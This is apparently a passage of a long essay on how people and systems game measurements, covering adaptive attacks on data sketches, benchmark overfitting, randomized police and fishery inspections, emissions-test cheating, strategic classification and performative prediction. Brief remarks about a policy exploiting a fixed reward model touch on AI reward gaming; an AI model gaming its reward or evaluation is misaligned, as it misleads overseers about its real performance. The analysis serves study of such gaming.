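Randomness chosen once can leak in the same way as hidden labels. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, Woodruff and Zhou (2026) describe an inspector who keeps each item in a stream with a fixed probability, and an adversary who sees which items are kept. The adversary first sends 0.5. If the inspector keeps it, the adversary makes all later values higher, and if not, lower. The adversary then keeps sending the midpoint of the remaining range. The inspector's final sample consists of exactly the smallest values in the stream, although every choice was random and fair. The attack only works if the values can be divided more and more finely.

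Systems that process large amounts of data often keep a short summary, called a sketch, in place of the data. One classic sketch estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items, which is large when a few items dominate. It gives each item a random sign, plus or minus, keeps a running total of the signed counts, and squares that total to get the estimate. If two items have counts of 3 and 4, the estimate is 49 when their signs match and 1 when they differ. These average to 25, the correct value. Real systems average many such estimates to reduce the error.

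An adversary who can add and remove items can learn which items have the same sign in a single total. The adversary adds one copy of the first item and then one of the second. If the estimate rises to 4, the signs match and the adversary keeps the second item. If it drops to 0, the adversary removes the second item. After testing 1,000 items this way, the adversary has kept about 500, all with the same sign. The true sum of squares is then about 500, but the estimate is about 250,000.

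*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proves that every linear sketch, a summary whose entries are fixed weighted sums of the data, has this weakness unless it is nearly as large as the data. The attacker sends random inputs and notes which ones the system reports as large. These inputs tend to lean slightly towards the directions the sketch measures. By combining many of them, the attacker finds a direction that lies almost entirely within the space the sketch measures, then repeats the process to find others. Once the attacker knows nearly all of these directions, it can build large inputs that the sketch can hardly distinguish from zero. The number of queries needed grows only as a power of the sketch's size. Adding fresh randomness to each answer does not prevent the attack, although noise does help with the simpler averages that Dwork and colleagues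 studied.

Choosing new random weights for each question would defeat the attack, but this requires measuring the data again, which a system that has kept only the sketch cannot do. Hardt and Woodruff also mention a ship that uses radar to avoid missiles. The attacker can watch how the ship moves in response to each attack, while the radar must keep the same weights for efficiency.

Later researchers found several repairs. If items can only be added, the system can run a few dozen independent sketches and show one sketch's answer until the estimate has roughly doubled, then discard that sketch and switch to the next. A total that starts at one and never exceeds a million can double only about 20 times, so the system does not run out of sketches. Like the Ladder, this method reveals something new only after a large change. For a sketch that finds the most frequent items, *On the Robustness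 of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an adversary can break the standard version with about as many queries as the size of the sketch, while the paper's modified version can withstand roughly the square of that number.

Removals make the problem harder because the total can rise and fall any number of times, but two papers solve it for some important quantities without storing most of the data. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) gives an accurate method for the sum of squares. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to a family of related quantities, including the number of distinct items. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem still holds, so these methods cannot work by keeping one fixed linear sketch.

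### How much overfitting happened in practice?

Researchers who tested real benchmarks found much less damage than these attacks would suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for about a decade. The team followed the original collection procedures as closely as possible, but accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test. Models that did better on the old test led by even more on the new one. If repeated use of the old test had caused the drop, the gains of the most recent models should have shrunk. The researchers therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images, which is a distribution shift.

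In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. (2019) compared scores from 120 Kaggle competitions on the public leaderboard, which contestants had seen many times, with scores on the final test, which the organisers used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that such comparisons often revealed significant overfitting, but they cited individual competitions and forum discussions. The larger study is better evidence of what usually happens, though it does not rule out substantial overfitting in individual competitions.

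One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use the holdout set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm themselves. The voting attack relies on tiny score differences between bad submissions, which an honest contestant would ignore.

The similarity of good models probably also limits how much the best score can rise by luck. In the photo competition, the best submissions tended to fail on the same cases. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of 10,000 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, their scores will typically differ by about 0.6 points through luck alone. If they disagree on only 4% of the cases, the typical difference is about 0.2 points. Trying many similar models is therefore less likely to produce a high score by luck than making the same number of random guesses.

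The competition rules also discouraged gaming. Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit and awarded prizes based on the final test, so they gained nothing lasting by exploiting the public leaderboard.

These conditions are weaker where the public score is itself the goal, where no unused test exists, or where developers can try many versions in private and publish the best. They are also weaker when a program searches for improvements, since it can make thousands of small changes and keep every one that raises the score even slightly. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he argues that they have worked despite the standard complaints about gaming and overfitting but now face a crisis.

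Training against a reward model is even less like competing on Kaggle. The training algorithm receives a precise score for every answer the policy writes, and it uses small differences between poor answers as well as clear improvements on the best one. The good record of ImageNet and Kaggle is therefore weak evidence that a fixed reward model can stay reliable under the same amount of use.

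## Does it help to keep people uncertain about what will be checked?

An attacker who games a leaderboard needs many queries because they start out knowing nothing about the hidden labels, but a student who knows which topics an exam will cover, or a driver who knows where the police will be, can game the check without any. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) trace the idea of keeping such information secret to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they could not tell which part the exam would test. In 2004, Bevan and Hood made a similar case in the British Medical Journal for hospitals in England, which the National Health Service scored on published lists of indicators.

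### A small chance of a large reward

Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the exam covers one of them, and a student who knows that topic earns a reward worth 100. If the school keeps the topic secret, each has a one in ten chance of coming up, so learning a topic is worth 10 on average. A student who needs time and effort worth 8 to learn each topic will learn all ten, while a student who needs 12 will learn none. If the school announces the topic, both students will learn only that one, because it is worth the full 100 and the others are worth nothing.

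*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) argues that whether uncertainty helps depends on how much people gain by breaking the rules. Suppose the police can watch one of ten stretches of road, and the fine for speeding is 100. If drivers don't know which stretch is watched, the expected fine on each is 10. A driver who gains 8 from speeding on a stretch will then obey the limit on all ten, but will obey it on only one if the police announce where they are. A driver who gains 12 will speed everywhere if the police hide, but will slow down on the watched stretch if they announce it. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated for people who find it hard to comply, which for slow learners means telling them exactly what the test requires.

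Most classes contain both kinds of student. If learning a topic takes effort worth 8 to half the students and 12 to the rest, students learn an average of five topics each when the exam topic is secret and one when the school announces it. Secrecy produces more learning overall if more than a tenth of the class has the lower figure, but the other students learn nothing. The school could get everyone to learn everything by raising the reward above 120, or by examining two topics for 100 each, which makes each topic worth 20 on average, but either change takes more resources. Secrecy therefore makes a limited number of checks cover more material only if the average reward or penalty is still large enough to matter to the people being checked.

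When the average fine is too small to deter drivers, police can concentrate their checks and vary where they do so. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random bursts of intense checking. A driver who gains 12 from speeding ignores an average fine of 10. If the police double their patrols on half the days and don't patrol on the rest, the average fine on patrol days is 20, and the driver slows down on those days. This works only if drivers can tell when a crackdown is on, because otherwise they still expect an average fine of 10.

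### Why a coin toss can balance effort

Lazear's exam is secret because it cannot cover everything. Ederer and colleagues ask whether uncertainty can help even when the designer measures everything and the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each measure. Their examples include the law school rankings in the magazine U.S. News, which added up several indicators with known weights. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise the median test score of those who remained, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

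In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer sees a score for each task, equal to the effort plus random noise, and pays a fixed amount per point. The worker finds one task easier than the other and knows which, but the employer does not. For a worker who prefers task 1, the cost of efforts e₁ and e₂ is

½(e₁ + λe₂)²

where λ is at least 1 and measures how much harder task 2 is. The employer would like the two efforts to be similar.

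Suppose λ is 1.1 and the employer pays 5 per point on both tasks. Effort on task 2 costs the worker 10% more and earns the same, so the worker puts in 5 units on task 1 and none on task 2. An employer who knew the worker's preference could offset it by paying 10% more for task 2. An employer who didn't know it might offer two pay schemes, one meant for each kind of worker, and let workers choose. But a worker who prefers task 1 will choose the scheme that pays extra for task 1 and work only on that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such transparent schemes can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

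Now suppose the employer promises to toss a coin after the work is done, and to pay 10 per point on one task and nothing on the other. The average pay per point is still 5 for each task, but a worker who puts 5 units into task 1 will earn either 50 or nothing. A worker who dislikes risk can insure against the coin by working on both tasks. How far they go depends on what an extra unit of pay is worth to them in each outcome. They shift effort towards task 2 until money is worth λ times as much to them when task 2 pays as when task 1 pays. In the model, this happens when

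e₁ − e₂ = ln λ / (rβ)

where β is the pay per point on the winning task and r is the worker's aversion to risk. With r at 0.1, the worker puts about 2.3 units into task 1 and 2.2 into task 2. If task 2 were twice as hard as task 1, the efforts would be about 1.6 and 0.9. And if the worker were fifty times less averse to risk, they would give up task 2 altogether, even with λ at 1.1. The result therefore gives no reason to expect balance from an AI system trained to maximise its average reward on randomly chosen criteria, since such a system is indifferent to risk.

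The employer has to pay for this balance. The coin adds little risk once the worker has spread their effort, but the noise in the scores matters more. When both tasks pay 5 per point, a lucky score on one often offsets an unlucky score on the other. That can't happen when only one task pays, at 10 per point. If the noise on the two tasks is unrelated, the variance in pay from noise doubles, and a risk-averse worker will want higher pay to accept it. If the noise always moves the two scores together, they never offset each other, so the variance is the same under both schemes.

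In the model, transparent schemes always do better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer does not care enough about balance between the tasks. Random weights do best when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they are very averse to risk but the scores are precise. In these cases the employer can do almost as well as if they knew the worker's preference.

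All of this assumes that pay rises in a straight line with each score. A worker facing a coin toss cares most about the outcome in which they earn less, so the scheme works much like a rule that pays mainly for the lower of the two scores. An employer could write down that rule instead. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that such a transparent scheme would always be cheaper, because it gives the worker the same incentives without the gamble, but they argue that people would find it hard to understand. That may be true of the exact formula, but a requirement to pass both halves of an exam is easy to understand and would have some of the same effect without secrecy.

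### Moving police checkpoints

Both models assume that people know the odds. In practice, people have to learn them, and a trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan measured how quickly drunk drivers do so. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) worked with 223 police stations over two rounds in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in each area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold checkpoints at the top-ranked place, on a regular day as far as possible, and 72 to move them among all three places on random days. The other 76 held none. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

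The number of drunk drivers caught would have been a poor measure of success, because it falls both when people stop driving drunk and when they take another road. The researchers instead counted night-time accidents and deaths across each station's whole area, during the campaign and for 90 days afterwards.

| Checkpoints | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and rotating together | −17% | −25% |
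| Rotating only | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed only | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints alone in their abstract, but to both kinds of checkpoint together in their text and tables. J-PAL, the research centre that supported the trial, summarised an older draft in *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. That summary also gives the figures for both kinds together, and puts the effect of rotating checkpoints at 29% for accidents and 30% for deaths.

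The evidence is much stronger for accidents than for deaths. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.49), and the fall in deaths at rotating stations is only marginally significant. The trial's public registry entry (Banerjee 2017, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*) dates from more than five years after the last checkpoint, so readers cannot use it to confirm which comparisons the researchers planned in advance. More than a third of the assigned checkpoints never took place.

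Other results suggest that drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were. After ten weeks of checking, the police caught about one fewer drunk driver per night at those stations, a large drop given that the average across all checkpoints was about 1.3. The number hardly changed at rotating stations. Each extra weekly checkpoint at a fixed place also reduced the number caught per night by about half a driver, while extra rotating checkpoints had no such effect. Daytime accidents rose slightly at rotating stations, but the rise was not statistically significant. If it is real, some people may have started drinking and travelling earlier in the day.

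After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint in each area, always on the second-ranked road. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers at rotating stations than in areas with no campaign. At fixed stations they caught 32% fewer, even though they had never checked the second-ranked road there before. Drivers seem to have taken a checkpoint on one road as a sign that they might be checked on the other. The estimate for fixed stations was imprecise, and the effect there lasted only about 39 days.

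To explain these patterns, Banerjee and colleagues built a model in which a driver chooses each night between three roads and staying at home, and learns about a road only by using it. The driver starts with an estimate of the chance of meeting the police on each road, which counts as much as a certain number of nights of experience. On the second road, the starting estimate was about 12% and counted as much as roughly eight nights. One evening with a checkpoint would raise it to 21%, and one without would lower it to 11%. On the first and third roads, the starting estimates carried almost no weight, so a single trip could change a driver's mind completely. In simulations of the fixed stations, drivers therefore tried the third road, found no police there and went back to drinking and driving, while many continued to avoid the second.

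The researchers then used the model to find the best way to spend 20 checkpoints in 120 days.

| What drivers believe at the start | Start announced? | Best length | Share on the first road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs estimated from the trial | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| Beliefs estimated from the trial | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct beliefs about the police's plan | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
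| Correct beliefs about the police's plan | Yes | over 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

Drivers who have never seen a checkpoint campaign do not expect police on the quieter roads, so the police have to appear there often enough to convince them. Once drivers know how the police operate, a short campaign on the busiest road is enough to remind them, as long as every road keeps some chance of a checkpoint. Announcing that a campaign has begun helps in both cases. The police can therefore announce their overall plan and keep only the night and place secret, just as a school can say it will draw ten exam questions from a bank of two hundred without saying which ten.

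The figures of 97% and 100% are probably too optimistic. In the model, meeting a checkpoint is so much worse than missing a night's drinking that even a tiny chance of meeting one keeps people at home. The estimate of how much worse is imprecise, with a standard error nearly as large as the estimate itself.

The trial also does not show how much of the benefit came from unpredictability. Rotating checkpoints covered three roads and fixed ones covered one, so drivers in areas with rotating checkpoints had fewer good roads to switch to. The trial did not test a published timetable covering all three roads, which might have worked nearly as well or might have failed because drivers could choose a road without a checkpoint each night.

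### Learning when inspectors come, and how to fool them

A trial in Chile comes closer to isolating the effect of predictability, because it kept the planned number of inspections per week the same and changed only how regular they were. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce, but many street-market vendors sell it anyway. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency on 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between neighbourhood markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits in September 2015. Vendors caught selling hake lost their fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

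The researchers randomly assigned 39 of these circuits to visits on a consistent schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., and the other 44 to visits on days that changed from week to week. They also assigned some circuits one visit a week and others two. To find out what vendors really did, they sent 29 "mystery shoppers", most of them women in their forties, to ask for hake at the stalls. The shoppers did not know which markets the inspectors were visiting.

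The share of stalls selling hake fell everywhere during the month, including by 36 percentage points in markets without inspections. Predictable visits reduced the share by a further 6 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, and unpredictable visits reduced it by a further 19. The difference between the two is statistically significant (p = 0.036), although each estimate has a wide margin of error.

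Vendors who were inspected on a predictable schedule could sell on the days and in the markets that the inspectors skipped. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak find that the same vendor was more likely to sell hake in a market that inspectors had not visited than in one that they had. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the agency chose which markets within a circuit to visit.

Vendors also learned to pass inspections. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors tended to let them off. Stalls without a freezer were at least as likely to sell hake as frozen as stalls with one, and many vendors told the shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding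 it or selling it as frozen.

In the researchers' model, a vendor weighs the profit from selling against the expected fine. Suppose the profit is 1, the fine is 18 and the vendor thinks there is a 10% chance of an inspection, values close to those in their simulations. The expected fine is 1.8, so not selling is better. If the vendor then learns a trick that fools inspectors 60% of the time and costs 0.1 to use, the total expected cost drops to 0.82 and selling is profitable again. Each inspection makes the vendor more worried about future ones, but also gives them another chance to see where inspectors look.

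An unpredictable schedule prevents vendors from learning when an inspector will come, but they can still learn from any visit that inspectors accept "frozen" fish. More visits could therefore be worse than fewer, at least for a while. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that the more frequent visits "backfired", since they reduced sales by only 7 points, compared with 16 for weekly visits. But this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and the researchers had not specified their tests of the learning model before they collected the data.

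The hidden fish made the inspections look more effective than they were. Across all the inspected markets without the information campaign, visits cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points. The share selling hake in any form fell by only 13 points, and that fall was not statistically significant. An agency that judged its programme by what inspectors could see would have counted some of the gaming as success.

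Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tried reducing the profit from cheating. In some areas the agency sent letters, handed out flyers and put up posters that asked people not to buy hake in September. This campaign alone reduced the availability of hake by 13 points, about as much as the inspections did, and the vendors it affected did not hide or "freeze" their fish. The government later chose to expand the campaign instead of the inspections.

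Unpredictability also has drawbacks. The agency had to keep inspectors on call for longer. The researchers' model also implies that, in the long run, an agency with too few inspectors to deter sales everywhere should concentrate them on one market instead of making visits unpredictable, for the same reason that Lazear's school should announce the topic to students who find learning hard. Hiding what counts can also be unfair to people who are trying to comply.

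### Published schedules and predictable tests

Neither trial lasted more than a few months, and both introduced enforcement where there had been little. Long-running public programmes give some idea of what happens when a predictable check stays in place for years.

Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measured particle pollution only once every six days, on a calendar published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data to estimate pollution in the same areas on the days between. Pollution was higher on unmonitored days, by less than 2% on average but by more when an area was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some of them helped to time the reductions. Weekly patterns cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally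 often. But satellites measure haze through the whole atmosphere, which only approximates what people breathe at ground level.

Jennings and Bearak (2014) examined questions from state tests in three US states during the No Child Left Behind era, when schools faced penalties for low scores. The tests predictably covered some parts of the official curriculum year after year and left out others. Students did better on questions about skills that had carried more marks in earlier years, which suggests that teachers concentrated on those skills. But the topics were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may have another cause, such as test writers favouring skills that teachers would emphasise anyway.

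Air monitors could run every day, though that would cost more, and tests could draw on more of the curriculum. In both cases, the predictable pattern was largely a way to save money or keep results comparable from year to year.

### From a laboratory cycle to the road

For decades, European regulators measured cars' fuel use and exhaust gases in a predictable laboratory test, in which every car followed the same sequence of speeds for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers could tune their cars to that sequence and to the conditions of the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that in 2001 new cars used less than 10% more fuel on the road than in the official test, and that by the mid-2010s they used about 40% more. Much of the improvement in the official figures therefore did not occur in real driving.

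In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise a laboratory test and reduce nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. This works only if the car can detect some difference between the test and ordinary driving, which is easy when the test follows a fixed sequence of speeds.

In 2017, the European Union added a test on public roads for nitrogen oxides and the number of fine particles, using portable equipment attached to the car. The route, traffic and weather vary within set ranges, so a manufacturer can no longer prepare for one known sequence. Diesel cars approved under these rules emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than the previous generation. However, regulators also limited what a car may emit in road tests, so the improvement came from a stricter requirement as well as a less predictable test.

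The official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide still come from a laboratory test. Regulators replaced the old sequence of speeds with a longer and more realistic one, which is also fixed. New cars now carry meters that record their fuel use, providing a reference measure outside the test. In 2024, the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel on the road than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official carbon dioxide figures, mainly because people drove them on battery power much less often than the test assumes. Varying the test speeds would do little to correct the error for hybrids, because it comes from how people use the cars.

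## Should a rule anticipate gaming in advance or keep reacting to it?

A regulator who expects manufacturers to tune their cars to a test can keep the test and set a stricter limit to allow for the tuning. The rule can then stay public and fixed, but the regulator has to estimate beforehand how much gaming it will cause. Alternatively, the regulator can see how manufacturers respond and then revise the rule, repeatedly if necessary.

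### Allowing for faked scores

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the first approach as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant then spends money or effort changing their own details to get accepted. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original details. In one example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school, but if schools used it to choose students, parents could buy books and leave them unread. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side (the leader) commits first and the other responds. If Jury knows how much money or effort faking takes, it can work out how people will respond to each possible rule before it chooses one.

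Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, one with each true score from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Approval is worth 1 to everyone, each faked point subtracts 0.1, and people fake points if they would at least break even, so anyone will add up to 10 points to be approved. If the lender publishes a threshold of 50, the ten unqualified people with true scores from 40 to 49 fake their way to approval. If it publishes a threshold of 60, they would need more than 10 points, but everyone who is qualified can still reach it. Every decision is then correct, even though the ten people with true scores from 50 to 59 have faked theirs. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which raising the threshold from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

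| Published threshold | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people rejected | Average cost for a qualified person to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 65 | 0 | 5 | 0.24 |

The higher threshold does not reduce faking. At every threshold in the table, ten people fake their scores and spend a total of 5.5 doing so. All ten are unqualified when the threshold is 50, but at 60 all ten are qualified and would have passed honestly under the old rule.

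Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the figure in the last column the social burden. It counts what each qualified person would need to spend to pass, whether or not they choose to spend it. They assume that a better score always costs more to reach and that lowering one's score is free. Under these assumptions, they prove that if a rule is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best if nobody gamed, it also imposes a higher social burden. They argue that institutions should usually choose something between the two extremes. In the example, a threshold of 55 prevents half of the lender's mistakes and imposes about a quarter of the burden.

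The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose the burden of each faked point is 0.2 for some applicants instead of 0.1, so they can add only 5 points. A threshold of 60 now rejects the qualified people in this group who score between 50 and 54, and those who score between 55 and 59 bear twice as much burden per point as other applicants. A threshold of 55 would be right for this group but would let in unqualified people from the other one. Milli and colleagues find that making an institution's rule more accurate widens the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

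### What the designer has to know about costs

With one score and one cost per point, the lender can find the best threshold by simple arithmetic. Real rules use many details, and some are much easier to fake than others. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call separable costs:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here c(x, y) is the cost of changing a person's details from x to y, and c₁ and c₂ each assign a number to a set of details. The book example fits this formula because a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. For costs of this form, the method uses labelled examples to learn a rule that is nearly as accurate as any rule can be once people have gamed it.

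For costs in general, no efficient method can always come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which would mean that a huge class of seemingly hard problems is easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is, in general, at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a well-known class of local search problems. Both proofs concern the worst case, so they do not rule out good solutions to particular problems.

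Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They made assumptions about what changing a message would cost a spammer. For example, they assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a link to malware, because the link is the purpose of the message. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when they simulated only a little gaming and when their assumed costs were partly wrong. But real spammers never had a chance to respond to the rule, and they might have found changes the researchers had not thought of.

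A designer who does not know the costs can try to learn them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who publishes one rule after another to people whose true details and costs are both unknown. The designer aims to do nearly as well over time as the best single rule would have done, given how people would have responded to it. The early rules are partly experiments, and people are harmed by the mistakes.

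### A published rule in Kenya

The best evidence for anticipating gaming comes from a field experiment that first measured how hard it was to game the rule. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to install an app on the phones of 1,557 people. It imitated the apps of Kenyan lenders that decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. In one reported case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

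The researchers could not legally lend money, so they paid people according to predictions of characteristics such as income. Their app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. Participants had no reason to change their behaviour in some weeks, while in others the app offered randomly chosen payments for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers compared the two kinds of week to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake.

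They assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ costs a person ½cΔ², where c is a constant for that behaviour. If the rule pays b for each unit, the person stops when the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at Δ = b/c. With b in US cents and Δ in actions per week, c was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. Paying one cent per action would therefore lead to about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra calls. Incoming texts and calls were harder to fake than outgoing ones, and complicated features, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder to fake than simple counts.

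People in the top tenth for ease of faking found it at least twice as easy as those in the bottom tenth. Because of this difference, the designer cannot correct for faking by subtracting the same amount from everyone, such as 29 texts from each loan applicant's count. A high count might mean that an applicant is good at gaming the rule, and the lender cannot tell from the count alone. The researchers' method therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake, even if they predict income well when nobody is faking.

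In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. The researchers compared a standard rule, fitted to behaviour without incentives, with a robust rule that allowed for faking. Each used at most three behaviours. The standard rule for income added 0.63 shillings for each outgoing call and 0.07 for each incoming text, and deducted 0.40 for each outgoing text. The robust rule added 0.54 shillings for each outgoing call and deducted only 0.11 for each outgoing text. It replaced incoming texts with evening texts, deducting 0.12 for each.

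Some participants saw only the target, while others also saw the formula and an interactive calculator. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the payments, averaged across all targets.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to fake | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, formula published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When nobody was faking, the robust rule did slightly worse than the standard rule. Once people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower (p = 0.021). Compared with a hidden standard rule, error was 23% higher when the standard rule was published and 9.3% higher when the robust rule was published. On income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

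The experiment shows that a designer can measure faking costs and use them to make a fixed, public rule harder to game. But the average gain may overstate what the method would achieve elsewhere. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers chose the targets partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed enough to compare. They also changed their method during the study and corrected some errors. They calculate that the typical rule they used still had about 90% of the expected benefit of the final version.

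Phone use was a weak predictor. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income or in scores on an intelligence test, so even the robust rule would have been a poor way to find people with high incomes. Participants also faced each formula for only about a week. Borrowers who face the same rule for a year have more time to find easier ways to game it and share them, and an app that sent texts automatically could make texting easier to manipulate than the study measured.

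Rough estimates of the costs may still be good enough. The researchers' model predicted that publishing the standard rules would raise their typical error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual $4.13. The model overestimated the gaming but correctly identified which rules were vulnerable. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. These guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still predicted income much better than the standard rule, and predicted intelligence about as well.

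A simpler precaution is to leave easily faked behaviours out of the rule. In the simulations, this made the rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate overall, because those behaviours can still carry information. Faking can even improve a lender's predictions if the people it wants to find are also the ones who can fake most easily, since a strong response to the rule then helps identify them.

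### Refitting the rule to new data

Most organisations respond to gaming by retraining, which means refitting the rule on recent data. This needs no estimate of faking costs, but each new rule changes the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this with a map from each rule θ to D(θ), which again stands for the cases that arise in response to it. Retraining then repeats one step:

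θ(t+1) = the rule with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

A rule is stable if this step leaves it unchanged. The rules settle down to a single stable one if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly people respond to the rule. If the rule changes by one unit, turning the old distribution into the new one requires moving the cases by at most ε on average. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case changes, and γ is the smallest curvature of the loss. A larger γ means the loss rises faster as the rule moves away from the best one. Retraining two different rules once leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. When that fraction is below one, repeated retraining converges to the same rule from any starting rule.

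Suppose a company predicts how many sales calls its staff will log each day and publishes the prediction as a target. Staff make 10 real calls each and add fake ones in proportion to the target, so with a target of θ they log 10 + εθ. The company then sets the next target equal to the new average:

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)

If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε at 0.5 and a first target of 10, the targets are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they converge to 20. With ε at 1.2, the targets are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they grow without limit.

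At the stable target of 20, the company's prediction is exactly right, but half of the calls are fake. Retraining has made the model good at predicting gamed figures without reducing the gaming. The company would miss this problem if it judged the model by its error on recent data, so it would need a reference measure, such as phone records, to count the real calls.

The targets can also fail to settle when people respond abruptly. In a small example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 otherwise, much as a traffic forecast can become wrong when every driver acts on it. The retrained prediction then alternates between 1 and 0, and no single prediction is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses that retraining can quickly become unstable when small changes in a model cause sudden jumps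 in the data.

Even with smooth responses, retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the loss is curved sharply enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain that the improvement from each refit must outweigh the change in the data that the refit causes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that if this condition fails, retraining may still settle in some cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Lenders face a further difficulty because they observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) starts from the same convergence condition and studies cases with such gaps in the data.

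### Stable rules that still make avoidable mistakes

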